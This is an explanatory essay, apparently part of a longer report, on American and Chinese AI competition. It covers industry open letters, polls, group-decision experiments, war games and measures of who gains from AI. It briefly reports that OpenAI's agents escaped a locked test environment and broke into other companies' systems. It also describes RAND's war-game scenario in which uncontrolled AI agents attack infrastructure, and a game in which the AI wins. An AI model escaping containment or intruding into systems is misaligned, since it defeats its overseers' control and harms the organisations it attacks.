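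By August 3, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 organisations as signatories. The newcomers included OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models. Many others that signed this statement about American leadership weren't American, including the French developer Mistral, the German companies SAP and Siemens, and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. On biological weapons, he wrote that a capable model might help someone produce a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

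Individual employees signed the second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which came out on July 28. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warn that AI research may soon be automated and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing progress deliberately, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

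There were 1,224 signatures within a day and 1,324 by August 2. One signatory's count for the three largest groups, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, came to this:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These are small shares, and people who sign letters aren't a random sample of their colleagues. But some of the signatories were senior. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI's staff were conspicuously missing.

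The Decoder pointed out that the letter's signatories disagreed about what should come next. One OpenAI researcher described a "deadly race" that nobody would leave on their own, while another wanted a slower pace but promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did not think the letter went far enough, complained that readers would take phrases such as "emerging risks" to mean something much milder than the signatories intended. Mowshowitz agreed that the vagueness was deliberate but thought it was the right choice.

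OpenAI supported both letters, and Meta signed the first while its chief scientist signed the second, so the industry does not divide neatly into an open camp and a cautious one. The letters' requests are compatible in principle but conflict in practice, because a government can ask three laboratories to slow down much more easily than it can ask everyone who has downloaded a model.

An observer in Beijing could read these letters as evidence that American AI companies want to spread models freely, or that they want to build a brake on AI development. Much of the difference comes from what the companies sell. Nvidia sells more chips when many firms run their own models, whereas Anthropic depends on customers who pay for access to its models. The employees' letter shows that staff can also have concerns their company's sales don't explain. Because the companies disagree about what leadership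 means, it is hard to infer a single national interest in AI from what they say.

### How far ahead is far enough?

Amodei accepts that American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over China, so the size of that lead is very important. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that several people had told her on a trip to Washington that America should widen its lead first so that it could slow down later. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The policies she looked at implied that a larger lead was always better.

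Qian thinks American models are clearly ahead, since evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models months behind. People remain anxious because they also consider six other contests, which she calls the "but China" bundle. Three are over inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data) and three are over outcomes (commercial success, the popularity of open models and diffusion). Someone who loses the argument about models can always switch to one of these.

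For each claim, she asks whether it would let China overtake American models during a slowdown. On talent, famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much. On electricity, China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use without advanced chips. On data, only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese companies rarely share what they collect. The later stages of training, which use specialised data, have also become more important. By one estimate, they will take up 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

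Qian's main point, about chips, is much stronger than the rest, and Dan Wang's estimate of a sevenfold American advantage in compute supports it. She also objects that China has less electricity per person than the United States, but a data centre needs spare capacity nearby, which the national average per person doesn't measure. The sample of 87 researchers covers only people who had already moved to America, so it leaves out talented students who never left China.

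Her test is also less conclusive about the other three contests. As she says, whether China uses AI more widely may be irrelevant to who has the best model next year. But Ding thinks wide use makes a country powerful, so an official who agrees with him has reason to worry even if their own country leads at the frontier. That official should ask for better training and faster adoption, though, since slowing the most advanced research would do little harm to either.

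Qian's explanation is that people mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for usable capabilities, and a few striking examples for the whole country. They become anxious first and then find evidence to support it. American forecasters made a similar mistake with the missile gap, when they knew of one Soviet success and imagined hundreds of missiles.

If American officials become more afraid of China every time they widen their lead, they may never feel it is large enough. Anyone who proposes to get ahead first and slow down later could answer Qian by stating in advance how large the lead must be, as a number, and how it would be measured.

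### What the public wants

Opinion surveys show different priorities from the speeches. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against rivals such as China. Given a choice, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats chose the rules.

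About four in five of the same people thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans evidently want both to be ahead and to have safety rules, and see no contradiction. The pollsters did not ask in either question whether people would still want the rules if China took the lead as a result. Trump and many lobbyists say the country faces that choice.

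Outside the United States, pollsters have asked more about AI in daily life than about being first. In the first half of 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 people in 25 countries, not including China. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life and 16% were more excited than concerned; respondents could also say they felt both equally. In the United States 50% were more concerned, one of the highest figures in the survey. The median share who trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. So in most of these countries, if either the United States or China won the race, the rules would be set by a government that most people don't trust to regulate AI.

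Chinese respondents are much more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. When the public relations firm Edelman polled five countries in late 2025, 54% of people in China said they embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it. In the United States, 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it. Online polls in China tend to miss poorer and rural people, and respondents may be careful about criticising something the government promotes, but those problems alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Edelman's question also doesn't show whether people who embrace AI want China to beat America to it.

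All these polls predate the security incidents of 2026, which may have made people more cautious or more afraid of falling behind. When American leaders cited the race as a reason for fewer rules in 2025, only about one American in eleven preferred that approach.

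## Experiments and war games

Pollsters usually question people one at a time, but governments tend to settle foreign policy in small groups. Modelling a state as one rational actor relies on discussion in those groups to correct individual mistakes. Political scientists have run experiments to test whether it does. Other researchers have run war games, in which people act out a crisis over advanced AI and an organiser decides what happens next.

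### Groups and their members' biases

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, and three colleagues ran three large experiments for *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022). They compared people who decided alone with people who decided in groups, and looked for three errors that push foreign policy towards confrontation:

- Reactive devaluation is marking down an offer because a rival made it.
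- Intentionality bias is assuming that a rival did harm on purpose.
- Risk-seeking over losses is preferring a gamble to a certain loss. A general might choose a 50% chance of losing 100 soldiers over the certain loss of 40, although the gamble costs 50 lives on average.

Some groups had a hierarchy and others decided as equals. Neither arrangement significantly reduced the errors, and the groups were as biased as individuals. Diverse groups did about as well as homogeneous ones but were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

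The groups behaved much like individuals, so an analyst might reasonably predict a committee's choice from what one person would do, though that person would not be very rational. In *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (Harvard Gazette, 2022), Kertzer applied the result to the war in Ukraine. He thought the invasion's failures might tempt Vladimir Putin into riskier military action, and that discussion with advisers was unlikely to restrain him.

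The experimenters varied how groups reached decisions and who was in them, but did not give members conflicting interests, such as one protecting an export industry and another a military budget. The results therefore show how groups handle a problem their members share, which is a much easier test of unity than the bargaining between officials that Allison described.

In a later experiment, *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Kertzer and his co-authors asked individuals and groups to judge how determined an adversary was. Groups initially thought the adversary was more determined than individuals did, and they changed their minds less when they received new information. If beliefs about AI work the same way, then, to use invented percentages, an official working alone might put the chance that China is racing to AGI at 60% and lower it to 40% on learning that Beijing had turned away American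 chips. A committee might start at 70% and come down only to 65%. A government that wanted to reassure its rival would then need to send a much stronger signal to a committee than to a single official.

Experiments with teenagers in Uganda (1,679 participants) and Slovakia (630) suggest that groups can also be more hostile than individuals. The researchers compared individuals with randomly chosen teams of three, in a design that separated selfishness from a wish to do harm. According to their column, which Naked Capitalism (2019) reposted, joining a group made people nastier to outsiders. The samples were large, but a teenager's choice in an experiment is very different from a cabinet's decision.

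*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), another of Kertzer's projects, covers 2,685 real discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. He and his colleagues used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 decision-makers was. Confrontational choices became more likely as hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own leanings. Some of this pattern may come from presidents who had already decided and then consulted people who agreed. Still, the result fits poorly with a model in which "the United States" has one fixed attitude to force, because the attitude varied with who took part in the discussion.

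### A board game with companies in it

Since 2019, academics have been developing Intelligence Rising, a game about the arrival of advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes people around a table of cards and dice, playing government leaders and company executives. The game includes the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators run each session and judge the consequences of the teams' actions.

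*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. Races between the teams tended to destabilise the simulated world, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

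The facilitators also saw how hard it was to align companies' interests with those of governments. This could come up because companies had their own players. In a game with only one player for America and one for China, no company could have refused a government's request.

The study is weaker evidence that real countries will race. Some of the people who wrote it designed the game to simulate race dynamics between states and developers. Players expect competition, and the rules reward them for thinking about it. The findings about agreements are more informative, because a race doesn't require players to sign agreements or struggle to keep them. But these findings rely on what facilitators noticed across 43 games, and facilitators probably remember the dramatic games best.

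TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game session in Paris with 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

That exchange rests on two assumptions. The first is the moderator's theory of how Beijing would respond, which may be sensible but was not based on anything the Chinese team had done. The second is that the American team could simply decide. The real government is divided over chip sales and has never settled on a complete ban, whereas a team of friendly strangers at a table in Paris can quickly agree on one.

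### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's exercises divide the American side into more parts. Each one simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, where the heads of the main national-security departments prepare advice for the president. Between 10 and 16 people take part for two hours, without preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and a briefer describes a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Halfway through the exercise, the crisis changes, usually for the worse.

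*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for help.

The players disagreed about what being first would be worth. Those who believed that AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted an aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players more worried about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Others worried more about falling behind than about those dangers, and wanted to slow China down or speed America up. All the players had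 the same briefing, so the disagreement came from their beliefs about the technology.

The Robot Insurgency scenario, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times, begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. Players who suspected China called it an act of war and considered moving first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. But if an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought the United States could not do both, so they asked for better ways to trace an attack. In the second half, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

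This confusion over who was responsible is one of the exercises' most useful findings. A wrong guess could lead Washington to mobilise against the country whose help it most needed, even if no player wanted a race. Players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating compromised data centres.

RAND asked each player to represent the interests of an assigned office but did not require them to. Someone playing the commerce secretary could therefore ignore the department's interests and argue for the country as a whole. This probably makes the committee look more united than a real one, because a real secretary has a department budget to manage and faces pressure from companies and Congress.

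The format also encourages unity by requiring the committee to recommend a path to the president. To reproduce an event like the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, a game would have to let one player act while the others were still talking.

Few of the players in the four Robot Insurgency runs were senior officials. Smith and colleagues count 7 current or former principals and 10 current or former government staff among the 50 players. The rest were analysts. One run had 11 of the 17 players with government experience, and another had only one.

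### How the design can settle the answer

The designs differ mainly in whom they let disagree.

| Design | The United States | China | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root's game theory | One player | One player | Not primary players |
| Intelligence Rising | A team | A team | Teams of their own |
| RAND's Two Moonshots | A committee | Part of the script | Part of the script |

Root can reasonably assume consistent governments for his theory, but the results of a game that assumes this can't be evidence that governments are consistent. Two Moonshots has the same limitation on the Chinese side. Its script assumes that China is racing, so the exercise can't test whether it is. The players can argue about how to respond to the party's decision, but they can't discover that ministries are quarrelling over it, or that Alibaba wants AGI while the planners want automated factories.

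Two sessions of another tabletop game, AI Futures, suggest that the outcome can depend heavily on the qualities designers assign to the players. In one session, the American executive was competent, feared AI and led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and alarmed government, though it had much less leverage than the United States, and the companies and other players behaved roughly as people expect them to. The AI won easily. Two sessions prove little, but someone who saw only the first might conclude that one wise government is enough for the humans to win.

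Researchers do not seem to have published an AI war game that runs the same crisis twice, first with one player per country and then with divided teams. Kertzer's experiments compared individuals with groups, but did not give group members separate departmental interests. For AI, the nearest substitute is to add the disagreement in Two Moonshots to a simple model and see what happens.

In Katzke and Futerman's game, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, and nothing if it holds back while the other races. Suppose two members of the American committee agree that there is a 30% chance that China will hold back. Both then expect 3 from holding back. One values racing while China holds back at only 2, because the winner might lose control of its own AI. She expects 1.3 from racing, so she votes to hold back. Her colleague values it at 9 because he believes in a lasting first-mover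 advantage. He expects 3.4 from racing, so he votes to race.

A designer who wanted one American player would have to choose a single value. With the average, 5.5, the player expects 2.35 from racing and holds back. But if the committee's rules let either member start a programme alone, the country races. The one-player game would then give the wrong answer, even though the average represents the members' beliefs fairly, because the game leaves out the rule for combining them. If both members had to agree before a programme could start, the one-player game would be right.

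### From the table to a real decision

Two findings weaken part of the common objection that participants in these experiments and war games are not in power and the crises are imaginary. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the general public and found that political scientists had exaggerated the differences in how the two groups make decisions. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), he and his co-authors found no evidence that presenting a situation as hypothetical changed the results substantively.

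Researchers found that extra background detail weakened the effects they were measuring, and that the identity of the countries involved mattered in some situations. Teams could therefore make different choices in a game about "Country A" than in the same game about China. Running both versions would show how much of a team's response came from the country's name rather than the facts of the crisis.

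Time pressure may matter more. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue in *Shooting from the Hip* that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment that made people decide under time pressure. If they are right, a two-hour exercise with no preparation may push its players towards confrontation. A real AI crisis could be just as rushed, particularly if officials bypassed their normal procedures, as some players in Two Moonshots proposed.

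Taking a rival's perspective doesn't necessarily reduce tension. In a survey experiment that Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran in China and the United States, doing so often led people to favour escalation over cooperation. War games constantly ask players to take a rival's perspective, and organisers often hope this will make them more cautious.

The harder problem is that the games can't show how likely their scenarios are. Rich Girven, introducing the first published RAND report in the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, and described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of another scenario, Viral Uplift, with 119 participants, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds. More runs can reveal responses that nobody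 had thought of, and show which beliefs lead players to which choices. They can't show how likely China is to start a $200 billion programme, because RAND wrote that into the scenario. If every group recommended racing, that would only show how people like those RAND invites respond to that scenario.

A game could better test whether a country acts as one agent if its designers divided both countries into departments and firms, gave each player something to lose, and let some players act without permission. They could then repeat the crisis with one person in charge of each country. If the two versions usually ended in the same policies, treating each country as a single agent would be a useful simplification for crises of that kind. If they didn't, the records would show which department or firm had changed the outcome.

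## Measurements of who gains from AI so far

To measure who is gaining from AI, it helps to separate the forms a gain can take: profits for companies, wages for workers, consumer surplus for users (the value they get from a product beyond what they pay for it), tax revenue for governments, and military or political power.

Profits are the easiest gain from AI to measure because companies publish accounts, although many don't report their AI business separately. Surveys can roughly estimate consumer surplus. Labour statistics cover jobs and wages but don't show whether AI changed them. Tax offices don't record which receipts came from AI, and power has no agreed unit of measurement.

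### The inventor's share

In 2004 William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated that American companies since the Second World War had kept about 2.2% of the value created by the new technologies they introduced. The rest went to other people, mainly customers.

Nordhaus found that most of the savings from innovation reached customers as lower prices. A company that finds a way to make a product for $90 instead of $100 could go on charging $100 and keep the extra $10, or competition could force it to cut the price. Nordhaus could not observe this in every company, so he used national statistics to check whether profits rose sharply when productivity grew quickly, as they should have if innovators kept most of their savings.

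NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that the 2.2% comes from two numbers. Innovators keep about 7% of the value at first, and Nordhaus judged that this profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors copy them. If an innovation is worth $100 to society every year, the innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After 15 years it has collected about $34 out of $1,500, or 2.3%. Nordhaus's 2005 revision of the work, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and still found that innovators captured only a tiny fraction of the value.

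AI companies could keep more than this. Few competitors can afford to train a leading model, and a developer can reserve its best one for its own research. If a company kept 30% of the value at first and lost a fifth of its remaining profit each year, it would keep just under 10% of the total value over 15 years. But open weights and distillation make copying faster. If a company kept 7% at first and rivals halved its profit every year, it would keep less than 1% over the same period.

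Nordhaus studied only the United States, where most of the innovators and most of their customers were American. His estimate is good evidence that users gain more than inventors do, but it doesn't show how much of the gain crosses borders.

### What users would want for giving up AI

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures miss most of what users get from them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated this benefit by asking American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person was offered one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers estimated how much an average user would need to be paid to give up the tools.

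In March 2026, users valued generative AI at an average of $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, that is a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen estimates the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase came from new users.

Users varied widely in how much they valued AI. Half of the users in March would have given it up for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. The researchers capped valuations at $500, so this 12% accounts for $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half of the total surplus. If every user had valued AI at $11, the total would have been about $15 billion.

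Nobody surveyed had to give up their chatbot, and people may answer differently when the offer is real. The researchers think the same bias probably affected every survey, so their estimate of growth is more reliable than their estimate of the level. Their total also leaves out harms such as lost skills and compulsive use.

Users seem to gain much more than the companies charge them. Collis estimated that in 2024 Americans received $97 billion of surplus from generative AI while its makers took in about $7 billion, so about 93% of the total went to consumers. For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate of consumer surplus with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue. Neither comparison matches Nordhaus's exactly, because revenue isn't profit and the $14.2 billion excludes sales to businesses. When a law firm buys AI, the benefit may go to its partners, staff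 or clients, and a survey about chatbots can't measure who receives it.

In the same survey, the average user had 2.6 AI products, and people who used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude did not value AI significantly differently from one another. Chatbot makers may therefore struggle to raise prices, because someone who already uses two similar products can easily drop one that becomes expensive.

### Wages and taxes

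The evidence on wages is weaker. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study by three Stanford researchers who found that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, such as software engineering and customer service, fell 16% between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The researchers blamed AI, but a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh found that hiring for these entry-level jobs had begun to weaken before ChatGPT came out.

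Meanwhile, the total number of American software developers rose 8.5% in 2025 to a record 2.2 million, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft, which sells coding tools, suggests that cheaper software leads companies to order more of it. These findings don't conflict, because a profession can grow while its beginners lose out, but a single figure for "American workers" would be misleading.

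Tax revenue from AI is even harder to measure. One payment that clearly comes from AI is the US government's 25% cut of Nvidia's H200 sales to China. If the cut applied to all $2.4 billion of those sales in the three months to October 2026, it came to $600 million. That is a small sum for the US government, and it came from sales to China, the supposed opponent in the AI race.

### Where the money is

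The United States is far ahead on nearly every financial measure. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Dan Wang, in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, counts a dozen American companies worth more than $1 trillion and no Chinese ones.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
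| Private AI investment, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Share of world AI compute, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71%, five companies | Just over 5% |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, as a ratio (80,000 Hours) | 10 | 1 |
| Companies worth over $1 trillion (Wang) | 12 | 0 |

Estimates of the compute gap between the United States and China differ by more than a factor of two. Wang puts it at seven to one and 80,000 Hours at 16 to one. Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that American firms have about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%, which is also seven to one. Nearly all the estimates agree on the American share but differ on the Chinese share. Epoch AI's estimate of 5% for China leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, which could explain part of the difference.

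A high share price reflects expected profits, and only shareholders who sell have already gained. Nordhaus made this point about the dot-com boom. In his hypothetical example, faster productivity growth in the "new economy" added about $75 billion of value a year at first. If the companies could keep 90% of that, their shares would be worth $6 trillion more, close to the actual increase between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only 2.2%, the rise would be about $150 billion by the same proportions. Investors in AI companies are likewise betting that these companies will keep an unusually large share of the value AI creates, or that the total will be enormous.

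So far the suppliers have the most certain profits. Nvidia's data-centre business took in roughly $110 billion in the three months to October 2026, mostly from companies that still have to earn back what they spent. Some of the biggest suppliers are in countries that don't lead in AI models:

- Taiwan's economy grew by more than 8% in 2025, according to its statistics office, as exports of AI chips and servers soared.
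- SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of the memory used in AI chips, reported an operating profit of about 47 trillion won for 2025 on sales of 97 trillion won.
- ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, reported a net profit of €9.6 billion for the same year.

These figures are evidence against the idea that AI's gains go to the country with the best model. But national totals don't show who receives the gains. Foreign investors own most of TSMC, so a large part of its profit belongs to people outside Taiwan, and a Taiwanese worker in another industry may notice little of the boom. The suppliers' income would also fall quickly if the big American companies cut their spending.

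### Where the users are

Microsoft publishes the broadest regular count of who uses generative AI. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during each reporting period. The estimate starts with anonymous data from Microsoft's own software, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. According to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, this method captures only some use on Apple devices, and consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran were lacking.

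Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* ranks the United States 21st in the world for AI use in the second quarter of 2026, just behind Hungary.

| Country | Share of working-age people using generative AI, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 49.9% |
| France | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
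| Germany | 32.3% |
| World | 18.8% |

The South Korean figure comes from Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*. Neither of the top two countries makes the leading models.

Microsoft's figure for the US may be too low. It put usage at 28.3% in the second half of 2025, while the survey of US adults that Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely on found 56% using generative AI late that year. Many Americans use iPhones, and Microsoft has poor data on iPhone use. The exact ranking is therefore not very reliable, but it is probably true that people in dozens of countries use AI about as much as Americans do.

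Anthropic's Economic Index compares each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's own model, with its share of the world's working-age people. In the September 2025 edition, Israel used Claude about seven times as much as expected for its working-age population. A country with 1% higher income per person tended to have about 0.7% higher use per person. Claude isn't on sale in China, and many of its users are programmers, so the index covers a narrower group than Microsoft's does.

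Countries rank differently again in official business surveys. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that about 8% of Polish firms with at least ten employees reported using AI in 2025, compared with 42% of Danish ones. Yet Microsoft's figures for individual use in the two countries are almost identical, at 32.3% and 32.4%.

The difference matters because firms turn a technology into higher national income. Microsoft itself warns that widespread use doesn't show how much a country gains, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). In Microsoft's survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, the effect workers noticed was linked more than twice as strongly to company culture, support from managers and similar factors as to their own attitudes.

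### Is the gap between rich and poor countries widening?

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) described a "widening digital divide" between the Global North, made up of mostly rich countries, and the Global South, made up of mostly poorer ones. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that the gap has grown again since.

| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
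|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the global North and South has grown in every period when measured in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. Use has grown by about a quarter in both groups since early 2025, which widens the gap because the North started higher. "Widening" is therefore accurate, but it suggests that poor countries are falling behind faster than they are. Microsoft's averages imply that the South has about four-fifths of the world's working-age population and just over two-thirds of AI users.

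Much of the remaining gap comes from older inequalities. About 90% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access puts use among connected people at about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, so the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 7. Language also affects use, which jumped in South Korea after models improved at Korean and has been rising in Japan as models get better at Japanese.

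These figures count someone who asks one question in three months the same as someone who works with AI all day. Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries had been getting earlier technologies sooner but using them less intensively. Microsoft's headline measure can't show whether that is happening with AI. According to Infobae, users in the North mostly look for information and recommendations, while learning and acquiring new skills are prominent uses in the South.

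*The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, uses a model of the world economy to project how AI could affect incomes. The model distinguishes countries by how much of their work AI could affect, how ready they are to use AI, and whether they can get the necessary data and technology, and it lets industries and trade adjust over time. In the model, growth rose more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access in poor countries narrowed this gap but did not close it.

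Predictions of who gains from AI depend heavily on the model's inputs. A 2024 IMF study estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or trade on the street. A model that starts from existing jobs will predict small gains for a country with few office workers. It could easily miss a benefit such as medical advice in a village that has never had a doctor.

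The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) gives a similar warning in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), its report on Asia and the Pacific. The report argues that AI could reverse a long period in which poorer countries were catching up. It draws on indicators such as connectivity, skills and government capacity rather than on one forecasting model. The risk is plausible, but these indicators measure how ready countries are to benefit from AI, and nobody has yet observed the divergence in incomes.

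Differences within each group of countries are larger than the difference between the groups. The United Arab Emirates is 40 percentage points ahead of the United States, more than three times the gap between North and South. Differences between people in one country may be even larger. In the American survey, the median regular user valued AI at $37 a month more than the median infrequent user, and one-eighth of users received nearly half of the surplus. Men, older people and Asian users also tended to value AI more. Having a college degree or living in a city made no significant difference, and income was only weakly linked to how much people valued AI.

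### How far behind are Chinese models?

Published estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to nine months, and they measure different things.

Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7% for March 2026 compares scores on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. Arena turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. If the leader has a rating of 1,500 and its rival is 2.7% lower, at 1,460, people would be expected to prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The lead is slim, but both models answer many of the questions well, so this kind of test can't show much about tasks that only one of them can do.

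80,000 Hours found that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, as did David Sacks while he was Trump's AI adviser. A delay in months doesn't measure how much models improved during that time. If progress became twice as fast and Chinese developers stayed six months behind, the difference in what the models could do would also double.

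Both methods compare models that outsiders can test. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Anthropic restricts who may use Mythos, so the American lead could be larger than these methods show, though Chinese developers may also have unreleased models. The gap between publicly available models is the right measure for someone choosing a chatbot, but it could badly mislead a general worried about cyberattacks.

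The estimates of 2.7% and six months can both be right. They don't support the claim that China has caught up, but they also don't fit the idea of a lead that rivals cannot close. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with perhaps a seventh to a sixteenth of the compute, partly by using American chips and copying American models.

### Does access spread?

Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so the rest of the world can download models with roughly the same delay as China. Leicht estimated an even shorter delay for open models, about four months. The delay matters little for ordinary uses. If a capability is worth the same amount every year for ten years, getting it six months late loses 5% of the value.

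Cheap models reach users quickly. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) reports that DeepSeek became the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets in the weeks after its release. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* links DeepSeek's gains in Africa and in countries under sanctions to its free chatbot and a licence that lets anyone reuse the model.

RAND (2026) used website traffic to measure this more systematically. The Chinese share of the world market for chatbots and similar models rose from 3% to 13% in two months, mostly because of DeepSeek, and exceeded 20% in 11 countries. The total number of users was growing fast enough that traffic to American models also kept growing throughout, and other Chinese models didn't lose visitors to DeepSeek.

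Chinese developers charged between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones for comparable models, but RAND tested price, language support and diplomacy and found that none explained the pattern well. Price may matter less than it seems because most people never pay. Three-quarters of the American users in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey had no paid subscription. Price may matter more to businesses that send millions of requests a day, but website visits don't capture most of their use.

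The strongest models spread much less freely. Anthropic offers Mythos only to selected organisations, and foreign customers lost access to two models overnight in June 2026. An executive order from that month lets the US government and its chosen partners see new models before the public does. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) warn in *The AI Divide* that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind. The measurements so far fit this warning poorly for everyday use and somewhat better for cybersecurity, where countries that get a model six months late could be without a defence until then.

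### Who is ahead in using AI?

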